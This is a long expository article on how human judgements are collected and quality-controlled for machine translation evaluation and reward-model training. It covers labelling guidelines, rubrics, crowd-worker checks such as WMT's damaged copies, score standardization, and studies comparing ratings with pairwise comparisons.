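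Results from trained reward models don't settle whether detailed rules work better, either. Nvidia trained the same language model on several datasets and tested how often it picked the better of two answers. It scored 88.8% after training on *HelpSteer2* and 73.9% after training on the data from Bai and colleagues, which seems to favour detailed rules. But it scored only 66.1% with the original *HelpSteer*, whose labellers also had comprehensive guidelines. That dataset had only one labeller for each answer, and its answers came from a single, weaker model, so good instructions were evidently not enough without more labellers or better answers.

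Labellers might not follow the rules they are given. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Nvidia told labellers that length should not normally affect their preference directly, except to break a tie. Yet 31% of their written reasons contained a word such as "concise", "detailed" or "thorough". Some of these labellers may have meant that an answer was complete, which the rules allowed them to reward.

Rules can also create agreement where people really differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined cases from *HelpSteer2* and another dataset in which labellers preferred different answers. Most of these disagreements involved things like length, format or an ambiguous prompt, and errors contributed to only 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. A rule favouring the shorter answer would remove some of these disagreements, but only by replacing the labellers'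 tastes with the developer's. Rules seem easier to justify for facts and explicit instructions, where labellers can be wrong, than for style.

### Rubrics and experts

General rules have to cover every possible prompt. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. For the rainbow question, it might be:

1. The answer has three steps.
2. An eight-year-old would know all the words.
3. The answer explains that light reflects inside the raindrop.

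Suppose answer A meets the first two criteria in a rubric and answer B meets the third. A wins 2 to 1 if the criteria count equally, but B wins 3 to 2 if the third counts three times as much as each of the others. Helpfulness and accuracy still conflict, but the person who writes the rubric settles the conflict once, by setting weights that everyone can see.

Experts increasingly write such lists, and language models apply them. *ARISE-RL* (2026) gave a handbook to six experts, three in travel planning and three in research and academic writing. Each criterion had to be a single statement that someone could check independently, with an explicit condition for passing. Liu and colleagues similarly split summaries into simple facts. The six experts also wrote criteria for which tools, such as search, the AI should use. No shared task on translation or summarization had needed such criteria.

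*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, uses rubric scores to build preference pairs. Legal annotators write a rubric for each question using a reference answer, the task requirements and their knowledge of the law. A program scores the candidate answers where fixed rules suffice, as when the task is to predict a defendant's sentence, and a language model scores the rest using the rubric. The researchers then select pairs with a clear but not trivial difference in score, and a person checks each pair against the rubric.

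A reference answer gives these annotators something to check against, as translation judges have. But the researchers keep only the pairs on which the annotator agrees with the automatic score. This removes mistakes by the model and also cases where an expert saw a good reason to disagree, so the finished test can't show how often the rubrics fail.

Some evidence suggests that rubrics need to be specific. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) compares ways to predict which of two long research reports people preferred. General rubrics written by people did hardly better than chance. Rubrics that a model generated for each question were right up to 66% of the time, and the best of these came from models trained on human preferences.

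Comparisons by people remain useful even when a model writes the criteria. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric for a prompt and another uses it to choose between two answers. Both earn a reward when the choice matches the preference in the data. Labellers' choices used to train the reward model directly, and in systems like this one they also train the model that writes the rubric. Lambert classes rubrics as a form of AI feedback, and preference training as one of several stages in making a modern language model.

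### What developers have stopped publishing

Outsiders know much less about the labelling behind recent commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, follows the change at Meta. For Llama 2, Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons and described its grades and hiring tests. For Llama 3, it said it had improved the quantity and quality of its data and left out pairs of similar answers, but it gave much less detail about the preferences. For Llama 4, it said only that it used language models to help select good prompts and answers.

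Wang and colleagues had made a similar complaint about GPT-4, Claude and Gemini in *HelpSteer2*. Despite the lack of detail, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Nvidia had a reason to publish its guidelines, because it was releasing datasets for others to use. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also released written feedback on answers and edited versions of those answers, which they used to train one model to criticise answers and another to revise them.

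A model's habits are hard to trace to their source without the labelling instructions. If a chatbot gives long answers, its developer may have told labellers to reward detail, the labellers may have favoured detail despite being told to ignore it, or training may have exaggerated a slight preference. Researchers can investigate these possibilities for HelpSteer, because they have both the instructions and the labellers' written reasons, but not for a model whose developer publishes neither.

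## How are careless and inconsistent judgements dealt with?

Judges paid by the task earn more if they click quickly, which gives them a reason not to read the text. Even careful judges get tired or change their standards over several hours. Organisers look for these problems by comparing a judge's answers with that judge's earlier answers, other judges' answers, or answers known to be correct.

### Repeated and shared items

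The simplest check is to show a judge the same item twice, far enough apart that they are unlikely to remember their first answer. This can expose guessing and changing standards, but it misses judges who are consistently careless or mistaken, such as someone who gives every translation 80 out of 100 or misunderstands the instructions in the same way each time.

Giving the same items to several judges exposes a person who always answers 80, because the others' scores vary from item to item. But it uses several people's time on each item, and a disagreement between two judges doesn't show who is wrong. With three judges, the one who disagrees may be careless, or may be the only one who noticed a serious error.

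### Crowd workers in WMT's rankings

WMT first tried crowd workers in 2010, alongside its usual researchers. Workers on Mechanical Turk supplied 55,000 ranks for about $200, almost one and a half times as many ranks as the researchers supplied. But agreement between workers, measured by kappa, was only 0.20, compared with 0.49 between researchers.

Some workers were evidently guessing. Researchers ranked the hidden human reference translation at least as high as the machine translation it was compared with in 96.5% of comparisons, while workers did so in 83.7%. Random clicking would give about 67%, because ties count. The organisers suspected that two workers, with rates of 55.7% and 51.9%, had produced most of the bad data. This check needs no expert judgements, but a worker could pass it by identifying the human translation each time and ranking the others at random. It also stops working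 once machine translations are about as good as the reference.

The organisers also calculated each worker's kappa with researchers who had ranked the same translations. They tried removing the workers with the lowest kappa, and they tried keeping everyone but giving each worker's judgements a weight based on kappa. They did the same with the rates for the hidden reference. The table shows how well the workers' ranking of systems then correlated with the researchers' ranking:

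| Treatment of the workers' data | Spanish–English | French–English | English–Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.934 | 0.880 | 0.833 |
| Remove 300 workers by kappa with researchers | 0.965 | 0.920 | 0.354 |
| Remove 62 workers by hidden reference | 0.987 | 0.919 | 0.833 |
| Weight by kappa with researchers | 0.978 | 0.907 | 0.851 |
| Weight by hidden reference | 0.987 | 0.917 | 0.828 |

No method was best in every case. Removing 300 workers probably did so badly for English–Czech because that pair started with only 627 ranks. Weighting avoids such losses but leaves careless workers with some influence.

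Selecting workers by their agreement with researchers can also be too strict. As the organisers removed more people, the remaining workers naturally agreed more with the researchers, but eventually they agreed less with one another and chose the hidden reference less often. Some of the last people removed had probably been doing good work.

Paul, Sumita and colleagues (2012) tried other safeguards when crowd workers ranked translations of travel conversations in ten languages. They restricted where workers could live, set qualification tests and checked answers during the work. The first two screen workers before they start, so they can't detect carelessness that develops later.

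By 2013, crowd workers supplied about 70% of WMT's comparisons. To check their work, the organisers planted comparisons in which researchers had preferred one translation by at least six votes. They rejected work from anyone who saw at least ten of these and got more than half wrong. The test was lenient. Someone who gave every translation a random rank from 1 to 5 would get 40% of the planted comparisons right, if ties count as wrong. If the comparisons were independent, that person would pass a test of ten about 37% of the time.

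Kappa among the workers who passed was 0.075 for English–Czech, compared with 0.408 among researchers. The gap was smaller for French–English, at 0.321 compared with 0.405. When the organisers tried raising the pass mark from 50% to 80% on the Russian–English data, kappa rose from 0.234 to 0.395, but only 1,851 of 16,605 rankings remained. At 90%, kappa fell to 0.336.

In 2014 WMT returned to using only researchers as judges. It collected about 329,000 comparisons, down from 943,000, and relied on better ranking methods to make up for having less data.

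### Damaged copies

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, used a check that didn't require workers to agree with experts. WMT adopted a version of it for its trial of direct assessment in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Software puts 70 machine translations in a batch and makes damaged copies of ten of them. For adequacy, Graham's team deleted a run of words, such as four words from a sentence of 9 to 15. WMT replaced a run of words with a random phrase from the reference translations.
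2. The software hides the copies among the real translations. In the 2014 design, at least 40 other items separated each copy from its original. Ten exact repeats and ten reference translations brought the batch to 100.
3. The worker scores everything. A paired test then checks whether the damaged copies scored lower than their originals.
4. If the difference is not significant at p < 0.05, the researchers drop all of that worker's judgements.

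WMT used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the score differences by size. Suppose a worker scores eight originals above their damaged copies, by 30, 25, 18, 12, 9, 7, 5 and 3 points, and two below, by 4 and 2 points. Counting from the smallest difference, the two negative differences have ranks 1 and 3, which add up to 4 out of a total of 55 for all ten. Someone who couldn't tell the copies from the originals would get 4 or less about 0.7% of the time, so this worker passes. If the ranks of the negative differences had added up to 20, the probability would have been about 25%, and the worker would have failed.

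Bojar and colleagues report the results for 2016:

| | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1,307 | 864 |
| Workers who passed | 735 (56%) | 380 (44%) |
| Judgements collected | 341,520 | 130,720 |
| Judgements kept | 168,000 (49.2%) | 57,120 (43.7%) |
| Passing workers who were also consistent on exact repeats | 98% | 98% |

The 98% is weaker evidence than it seems. A worker counts as consistent if the same kind of test finds no significant difference between their first and second scores for the repeated items. Random clicking would produce no systematic difference either, so about 95% of random clickers would count as consistent. The repeats can show that a worker became stricter or more lenient, but not that the scores are meaningful. Most of the evidence that these workers were paying attention comes from the damaged copies.

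The filter can pass careless workers and reject careful ones. At a threshold of 0.05, up to 5% of random clickers will pass, so as many as 30 out of 600 could get through. Careful workers are more likely to be rejected if they judged few pairs or if the translations were already so poor that more damage hardly mattered. Graham and colleagues found that deleting two words from a long, bad translation often made little difference, so they deleted more words from longer sentences. The difficulty of noticing damage in poor translations may also help explain why only 37.8% of Turkish–English adequacy judgements were kept in 2016, compared with 57.3% for Romanian–English.

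Graham's team refused to pay workers who were obviously clicking at random, but paid well-meaning workers even when their work was unusable. Unusable work roughly doubled the cost of annotation.

A more basic limit is that the damage is easy to see, so the filter can show that workers are paying attention but not that they can judge good translations. A worker who notices four missing words may still miss a wrong tense or a subtle mistranslation. WMT was still using damaged copies in 2020, when its crowd workers scored a human translation from Chinese below the best machine systems, a ranking that professional translators disagreed with.

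### Strict and lenient judges

Careful judges can still differ in strictness, which is why WMT standardized the scores in direct assessment:

standardized score = (score − judge's mean) / judge's standard deviation

In this example, two judges score the same three translations:

| Translation | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Standardized score, both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 70 | 20 | −1 |
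| Fair | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Good | 90 | 60 | 1 |

Before the correction, the lenient judge's score for the poor translation is higher than the strict judge's score for the good one. Subtracting each judge's mean removes the difference in strictness, and dividing by their standard deviation removes the difference in how widely they spread their scores. Denkowski and Lavie had already discussed several such corrections for scores from untrained Arabic speakers in *Exploring Normalization Techniques for Human Judgments of Machine Translation Adequacy* (2010).

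Standardization doesn't detect carelessness, because the scores of a judge who clicks at random also end up with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, like everyone else's. Standardization also applies one correction to all of a judge's scores, even if the judge became stricter halfway through.

The correction also misleads when judges have seen translations of different quality. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, tested the effect by removing the human translations from WMT data for 2018 to 2020 and recalculating the scores. The order of the remaining systems changed in 4 of 21 rankings where judges had seen single sentences, usually from almost every system, and in 18 of 25 where they had seen whole documents, usually from only some of the systems. Many of the changes were small. Some of the data also identified only the task, not the judge, so WMT had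 standardized each task as if a different judge had done it, using averages that covered fewer systems and documents.

One remedy is to have every judge score the same calibration items and to calculate each judge's mean and standard deviation from those scores alone. Differences between the judges' averages would then come from the judges rather than the material. Knowles cautions that people may use the scale differently if the rest of their work is unlike the calibration items.

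### Gold questions and extra labels

A choice between two chatbot answers has no score to standardize. Developers can instead mix gold questions, whose answers are already known, into the real work, as WMT did with planted comparisons in 2013. For preferences, the "known" answer is usually the researchers' own choice. OpenAI and Meta tested annotators' agreement with their researchers when hiring, and Stiennon's team also monitored it afterwards.

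Gold questions work best when one answer is clearly worse, for example because it ignores the prompt. They help identify people who aren't reading, but are little use for measuring how well someone judges answers of similar quality. On harder questions, the researchers' choice may not be the only reasonable one. A labeller who agreed with the researchers' choices 73% of the time, as often as Stiennon's researchers agreed with one another, would fail a 20-question test with a pass mark of 15 almost half the time.

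Collecting several labels for each pair reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If each labeller independently picks the better answer 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%. The improvement is much smaller if labellers make the same mistakes, such as believing an invented fact that none of them looked up. The extra labels also use money that could have paid for labelling new pairs.

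### Keeping the labels that agree

Nvidia used extra labels to remove outliers. For *HelpSteer2*, at least three people labelled each answer, and two more labelled it if the first three disagreed strongly. Nvidia then kept the three labels closest to one another. *HelpSteer2-Preference* and *HelpSteer3-Preference* applied the same idea to comparisons and left out pairs on which labellers still differed widely.

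Discarding labels that disagree with the others removes slips, but it also raises the agreement among the labels that remain. For example, if five people choose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three will always make the same choice, and keeping three matching labels gives 100% agreement.

The effect is almost as strong on a scale from 0 to 4. Suppose five people score every answer at random, so that weighted kappa with quadratic weights is 0. If a developer keeps only the three closest scores for each answer, the average squared difference between two scores falls from 4 to about 0.63. The difference expected by chance, recalculated from the remaining scores, falls only to about 3.5. Weighted kappa therefore rises to 1 − 0.63/3.5, or about 0.82, which is above the 0.8 that many dataset builders treat as reliable, even though all the scores were random.

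Nvidia's labellers were not guessing, and only disputed items received five labels, so the effect on its figures should be smaller. Still, agreement calculated after the removal describes the cleaned dataset rather than how well the labellers agreed. Only agreement calculated on all the original labels can be compared with WMT's figures.

### When the outlier has a different opinion

Dropping the odd one out makes sense if that person made a mistake. If people want different things, it makes the majority look larger than it is. Suppose 60% of users prefer an answer in paragraphs and 40% prefer a list, and five randomly chosen users label each pair:

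| What the developer keeps | Share of training labels that favour paragraphs |
|---|---|
| All the labels | 60% |
| The majority choice for each pair | 68% |
| Only pairs on which all five agree | 88% |

With two possible answers, keeping the three most similar labels is the same as taking the majority choice. Removing disagreement can have a large effect on a reward model. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the labels would score paragraphs about 0.4 points above lists, while one fitted only to unanimous pairs would score them 2 points above. A chatbot trained with the second model might avoid lists even for the many users who like them.

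Checks that compare a person's judgements with one another are less likely to remove such opinions. Someone who prefers lists should make the same choice when the pair comes up again, while a careless person often won't. The filter based on damaged copies has the same advantage, because it keeps consistent workers even if their scores differ from the experts'. But neither repeats nor agreement can distinguish a considered preference from a lazy rule such as always choosing the longer answer. A padded answer that leaves out an essential fact could help test for that rule.

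Removing a label is easier to justify when the labeller missed a factual error, but errors contributed to only a minority of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues studied.

### Attention checks and workers who use language models

Current tools automate several of these checks. In Pearmut, the software used for WMT 2026, a researcher can require that a translation receive a particular score or error mark, or that it score higher than a deliberately bad one. Zouhar and Kocmi describe two ways to use such items. In a tutorial, the software warns judges who get an item wrong and makes them correct it before continuing. In an attention check, it records the result without telling the judge. At the end, it shows each judge a code for accepting or rejecting their work, depending on how many checks they passed.

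Such checks assume that a person is answering. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that between 33% and 46% of Mechanical Turk workers on a summarizing task had used a language model. People have more reason to use one when writing a summary than when choosing between two answers, so the figure may not apply to preference labelling. But a worker could just as easily paste two answers into a chatbot and ask which is better.

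A capable model would detect most damaged copies and answer most gold questions correctly. If many workers used the same model, they would also agree more often, so a filter based on agreement could favour them over people who did the work themselves. A reward model trained on their labels would then learn another model's preferences. Nvidia told labellers not to use chatbots, but passing these checks doesn't show that someone followed the rule.

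Pearmut can deliberately assist judges by showing them errors that an automatic metric has marked and letting them correct its marks. This saves time, but judges may accept the marks too readily, and their judgements are no longer independent evidence of how good the metric is.

### People and metrics in one ranking

Choosing judges for their agreement with experts also raises the question of whether a person should be preferred to a program. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) ranked human judges and automatic metrics together by how well they reproduced one set of expert MQM judgements. They used only segments for which they could divide the raters into separate groups, so that no rater contributed to both the expert standard and the judgements being ranked.

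The table shows some of the results. Both measures are percentages, and higher is better:

| Test set | Source of the judgements | Order of systems | Order of translations of one segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2020 | Experts, MQM | 96.5 | 58.9 |
| | BLEURT-20 (metric) | 85.5 | 51.7 |
| English–German, 2022 | Experts, MQM, first group | 94.5 | 55.6 |
| | Experts, MQM, second group | 92.6 | 61.1 |
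| | MetricX-23-QE-XXL (metric) | 94.9 | 57.6 |
| | DA+SQM judges | 66.6 | 46.0 |
| English–Spanish, 2024 | ESA judges | 80.1 | 63.8 |
| | CometKiwi-XXL (metric) | 86.1 | 67.2 |

In 2020, the experts agreed with the standard more closely than the metrics did. In later years, the best metrics often matched or beat human judges, including some experts who used the same MQM protocol as the standard. A rule that kept only the judges closest to the standard would have kept MetricX in 2022 and dropped the people who used DA+SQM.

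Proietti and colleagues think it is too early to claim that metrics evaluate as well as people. Their segment-level measure favours continuous scores, which metrics produce but people usually don't. Some of the human judgements may have been poor. For English–German in 2023, most human judges were statistically tied with simple metrics such as BLEU, though only 145 segments were available. The translations may also have been too easy to judge. In one test, a metric that measured only fluency ordered systems as well as the ESA judges did. A metric can also score highly because it has learned the habits of the particular experts who set the standard, not because it judges translations better.

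## Is comparing more reliable than rating?

Evaluation designers often argue that comparisons are more reliable than ratings because choosing the better of two texts is easier than scoring each one. Most direct tests find higher agreement for comparisons, but the gain ranges from large to almost nothing. Switching from rating to comparing also usually changes several things at once, some of which could be changed while still using ratings.

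### Where comparing did better

*Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (Belz and Kow, 2010) reported three pairs of experiments on computer-generated English. In each pair, some people rated texts one at a time. Others saw two texts and moved a slider towards the better one, moving it further for a stronger preference. The texts were Wikipedia introductions in which systems had chosen how to refer to people, weather forecasts for offshore oil rigs, and short phrases that picked out one piece of furniture or one face from a set of images. The table gives Kendall's W, which measures how closely judges agree on a ranking, from 0 to 1.

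| Texts | Quality | W, rating | W, comparing | Significant differences between systems, rating | Same, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Clarity | 0.543 | 0.717 | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 |
| | Fluency | 0.760 | 0.725 | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Forecasts | Clarity | 0.497 | 0.626 | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 |
| | Readability | 0.533 | 0.542 | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 |
| Furniture and faces | Clarity | 0.471 | 0.573 | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
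| | Fluency | 0.676 | 0.654 | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 |

Comparing raised agreement on clarity every time but made little difference to agreement on fluency. The last two columns overstate the advantage of comparing, because there were 2.5 times as many comparisons as ratings for the forecasts and 3.5 times as many for the furniture and faces. For the Wikipedia texts, which had 300 trials in each format, comparing found more differences in clarity than rating did, and fewer in fluency.

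Best–worst scaling is another way to compare, in which the judge sees four items and picks the best and the worst. This settles five of the six possible pairs. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowd workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Workers either rated each term from −4 to 4 or picked the most positive and most negative of four terms. A term's best–worst score was the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative.

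The researchers split each method's answers into random halves and correlated the scores from the two halves. With equal numbers of answers, the correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling needed about 30% as many answers to reach 0.95. The gap was widest for 83 positive phrases that contain a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

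However, the comparisons took more work than the same number of ratings. Each term appeared in eight groups of four and ten workers judged each group, so workers read each term 80 times, compared with 20 times for the ratings. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) report in *Baby Bear* that best–worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as sorting items into categories. At that rate, 30% of the best–worst answers would take about a third longer than the full set of ratings.

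Han and colleagues looked for a cheaper method. Ten crowd workers used a slider to rate the sentiment of each of 100 product reviews, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the reviewers' own star ratings. The slider also produced a similar order to a repeated form of best–worst scaling, at a much lower cost. But the sentiment of a product review may be unusually easy to rate. When workers used the same slider for replies in a conversation, the correlation between them was only about 0.3. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) compared ratings with best–worst scaling when crowd workers checked summaries for factual consistency. Best–worst scaling was more reliable on both of the news datasets tested, while the reliability of ratings depended heavily on the dataset and the design of the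 task.

Comparisons also produced more agreement than ratings in a study of images. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in both formats, on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers used equal numbers of each.

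### Four possible causes

Comparing could raise agreement for at least four reasons:

| Cause | Why judges would agree more |
|---|---|
| Fewer answers | "A, B or a tie" leaves less room to differ than a seven-point scale |
| No personal scale | Judges don't need to share, or remember, a standard for what deserves a 4 |
| Easy pairs | Nearly everyone agrees when one text is clearly better |
| Shared context | Seeing two texts together can reveal what one of them gets wrong |

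The number of possible answers probably explains little of the difference in reliability between comparing and rating. Belz and Kow's comparison slider had far more positions than their five-point and seven-point rating scales, yet judges agreed more about clarity when comparing texts. The workers who rated product reviews were about as reliable with seven options as with a slider. Converting the 2007 ratings into three-way comparisons, as WMT's organisers did, closed only part of the gap in kappa.

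Judges' personal scales have a large effect on scores but a smaller one on the order of systems. In the furniture-and-faces experiment, people rated each phrase on an unmarked slider, and differences between judges explained more of the variation in clarity scores than differences between systems. But judges who rated fluency agreed on the order about as well as those who made comparisons. If judges differ only in strictness, researchers can correct for it by standardizing the scores, without switching to comparisons.

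Standardizing doesn't help when a judge's scale drifts. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had workers rate 180 terms twice, and 37% of the second ratings differed from the first. The longer the interval, the more often workers changed their minds. A comparison avoids some of this drift because the judge considers both items together. Kiritchenko and Mohammad published no matching figure for repeated best–worst answers, so their data don't show how much steadier those answers were.

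The choice of pairs can affect agreement more than the format does. Suppose two judges independently pick the better text 95% of the time when the difference is clear and 60% of the time when it is small. They agree on 90.5% of the clear pairs and 52% of the close ones. If four pairs in five are clear, their kappa is 0.66, but if only one in five is clear, it is 0.19. The best–worst experiment used random groups of four from a list running from very negative to very positive, so the groups would often have had an obvious best and worst. In the Wikipedia experiment, judges always compared a system's text with the human original, which may also have made many choices easy.

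### Seeing texts together

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, tried to separate the effect of the scale from the effect of seeing texts together. Crowd workers judged 100 short descriptions by each of three systems, which had written them from structured data. Some workers used a six-point rating scale. Others used magnitude estimation, in which a reference sentence has a fixed score and the judge gives a sentence that seems twice as good double that score. RankME, the new method, also uses magnitude estimation but has the judge score all the systems' versions relative to one another. The table shows agreement between workers as an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement:

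| Quality, judged in a separate task | Six-point rating | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The gain from magnitude estimation to RankME suggests that seeing texts together helps, especially where agreement is low. The gain from ratings to magnitude estimation is harder to interpret because two things changed at once: a continuous scale replaced the six options, and workers were given a reference sentence. Part of that gain may therefore also come from comparing.

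Whether workers judged the qualities separately mattered at least as much as the format. RankME's agreement on overall quality was 0.68 when they judged the three qualities separately and 0.10 when they judged them in one task. Informativeness was an exception, with the ordinary six-point rating reaching an agreement of 0.93 in the combined task and RankME only 0.72.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, controlled for more of the four causes. Professional translators judged news translations in three formats. In ordinary MQM, they marked the errors in one translation at a time. In side-by-side MQM, they marked errors with two translations in view. In the third format, they only rated how strongly they preferred one translation to the other, on a five-point scale. The same three people judged each translation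 in every format.

To measure agreement, the researchers converted all the results into "better", "worse" or "tie", so neither the number of answers nor a judge's general strictness could explain the differences. They also chose pairs of systems that an automatic metric had scored as similar, so that obvious choices would be less common. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

| | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Simple choice |
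|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Time compared with ordinary MQM | – | About 20% more | About 60% less |

Under these conditions, asking people to choose hardly raised agreement. Only side-by-side MQM produced a sizeable gain, and only for English–German. It probably helped because a translator who found an error in one translation could check whether the other had it too. When two English–German translations contained the same error, translators marked it consistently 79% of the time if they saw the translations side by side and 45% of the time if they saw them separately.

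Practice may also have contributed. The ordinary MQM annotations dated from 2023 and the side-by-side ones from 2024. Consistency rose from 46% to 64% even for English–German translations that had not appeared side by side. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing had sharpened the translators' standards in general, but another year of annotation work could have had the same effect.

### Easier is not always more reliable

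In these studies, easier or quicker judgements were not consistently more or less reliable. Translators took less than half as long to make the simple choice as to use MQM, yet they agreed about as often. Best–worst questions took longer than ratings but gave more reliable scores. In Kreutzer's study of translated subtitles, students found comparing slightly easier than rating, but their agreement was almost the same in both formats. A judge may be quick because the answer is obvious or because they missed something.

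A faster format can still give a more reliable ranking of systems for the same money, even if it is no more reliable for a single item. If a choice takes 60% less time, the same budget pays for 2.5 times as many judgements. With independent errors of the same size, this would reduce the standard error of an average by about 37%.

### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked people to rate answers by a small language model, Alpaca-7B, from 1 to 7. People also compared the same answers in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers then checked whether the two ratings in each of 500 pairs implied the same result as the comparison:

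| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same winner, or both gave a tie | 40.6% |
| The ratings tied but the comparison had a winner | 27.5% |
| The ratings had a winner but the comparison was a tie | 17.5% |
| The two formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasise that rating and comparing disagreed on about 60% of pairs. Chance agreement would have been about 33%, so kappa between the two formats is only 0.11. But reversals, where the formats favoured opposite responses, were much less common than cases where only one format produced a tie.

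Different people also disagreed within a single format. One person's comparisons matched the combined view of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit if only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons matched 63% of the time, so much of the apparent conflict between formats may be ordinary disagreement about similar answers. The researchers also found examples in which people seemed to weigh detail and accuracy differently in the two formats, but too few to show how often this happens.

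They then trained two reward models, one on ratings and one on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5 because they had too few human labels. For each of 553 new prompts, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. People preferred the picked answer to one from an older OpenAI model 39.2% of the time when the ratings-trained model picked it, and 45.1% when the comparison-trained model did. A random Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time.

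When people instead rated the answers, the ratings-trained model came out slightly ahead, gaining 5 points over a random answer while the comparison-trained model gained 4.3. Bansal and colleagues concluded that each test favours a model trained in the same format. The rating test is weak evidence for this, because a difference of 0.7 points on 553 prompts could easily be due to chance. The comparison-trained model was also trained on almost twice as many labels.

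Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* allows a closer comparison of the two methods because its labellers rated both answers to each prompt before choosing between them. The strength of their preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. This is much stronger agreement than in the Alpaca study, but each labeller gave both judgements together and could make them consistent. Still, when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, labellers consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Their preferences reflected differences too small to show on a five-point scale.

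Wang and colleagues trained several versions of the same language model on these data. They tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to give the better of two answers the higher score:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences ignoring strength | 92.7 |
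| Ratings, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Weighting by strength makes a "much better" pair count three times as much as a "slightly better" one. With this weighting, preferences scored 0.3 points below ratings, a gap too small to favour either. Combining the two did best, and a further adjustment raised the combined model's score to 94.1.

The labellers saw both answers when they rated, so the results don't show that rating answers in isolation would work equally well. The researchers also left out pairs with no clear overall preference, so the preference models were never trained on ties. When they tried to save work by turning ratings into preferences, the reward models were disappointing. Preferences seem worth collecting in addition to ratings, even from people who have just given the ratings.

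### What comparisons leave out

Because comparisons don't show absolute quality, choices between answers to the same prompt can't reveal which prompts a chatbot handles badly. Comparing items from different contexts solves only part of this problem, as Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, showed. Crowd workers judged political statements from 0 (very conservative) to 100 (very liberal). Some scored statements one at a time, while others ranked and scored five statements together. The researchers analysed the second group's answers in two ways, once using only the comparisons and once using the scores. The first column of numbers comes from an earlier group of judges:

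| Statement | Earlier average | Scored one at a time | Comparisons only | Scored five at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the republicans are useless" | 100 | 91.7 | 75.8 | 91.9 |
| "ebola is a virus" | 50.0 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| "democrats are corrupt" | 0 | 7.1 | 29.9 | 7.4 |

The comparisons put the statements in the right order but placed the extreme ones too close to the middle of the scale. Stretching the results to fill the scale would not always fix this. If every statement in a collection were liberal, comparisons could show which was the most liberal but not that all of them were liberal.

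Scoring items side by side recovered this information and saved work. On the political statements, four rounds of scoring five at a time were about as accurate as six separate scores for each item. When workers judged how common 150 verbs were, which can be checked against a large collection of texts, two rounds were about as accurate as three separate scores. But the software also chose which items to show together, favouring those that were uncertain and similar, so side-by-side viewing may not account for the whole saving.

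Other hybrids recover less information about absolute quality. A graded preference records how far apart two answers are, but not whether they are good or bad. The "neither response is valid" option in *HelpSteer2-Preference* identifies the worst pairs, but Nvidia excluded those labels when training its reward models. Zhao and colleagues instead used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points, and placed the others around them by comparison. With these fixed points, two methods of turning comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without them.

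Researchers can also lose this information in the analysis. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) describes a competition for systems that turn data into text. Crowd workers used RankME to score five systems' outputs together. The organisers then ranked the systems with TrueSkill, which uses only wins, losses and ties. One system was the clear winner for overall quality, but 11 shared second place.

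Side-by-side scores can change with the number of texts on screen, as they did by about 4 points in the tests of contrastive ESA.

### Which format suits which purpose

| Purpose | Format the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| Rank a few systems cheaply | A simple choice between two outputs |
| Find out what is wrong with each output | Error marking, with two outputs side by side |
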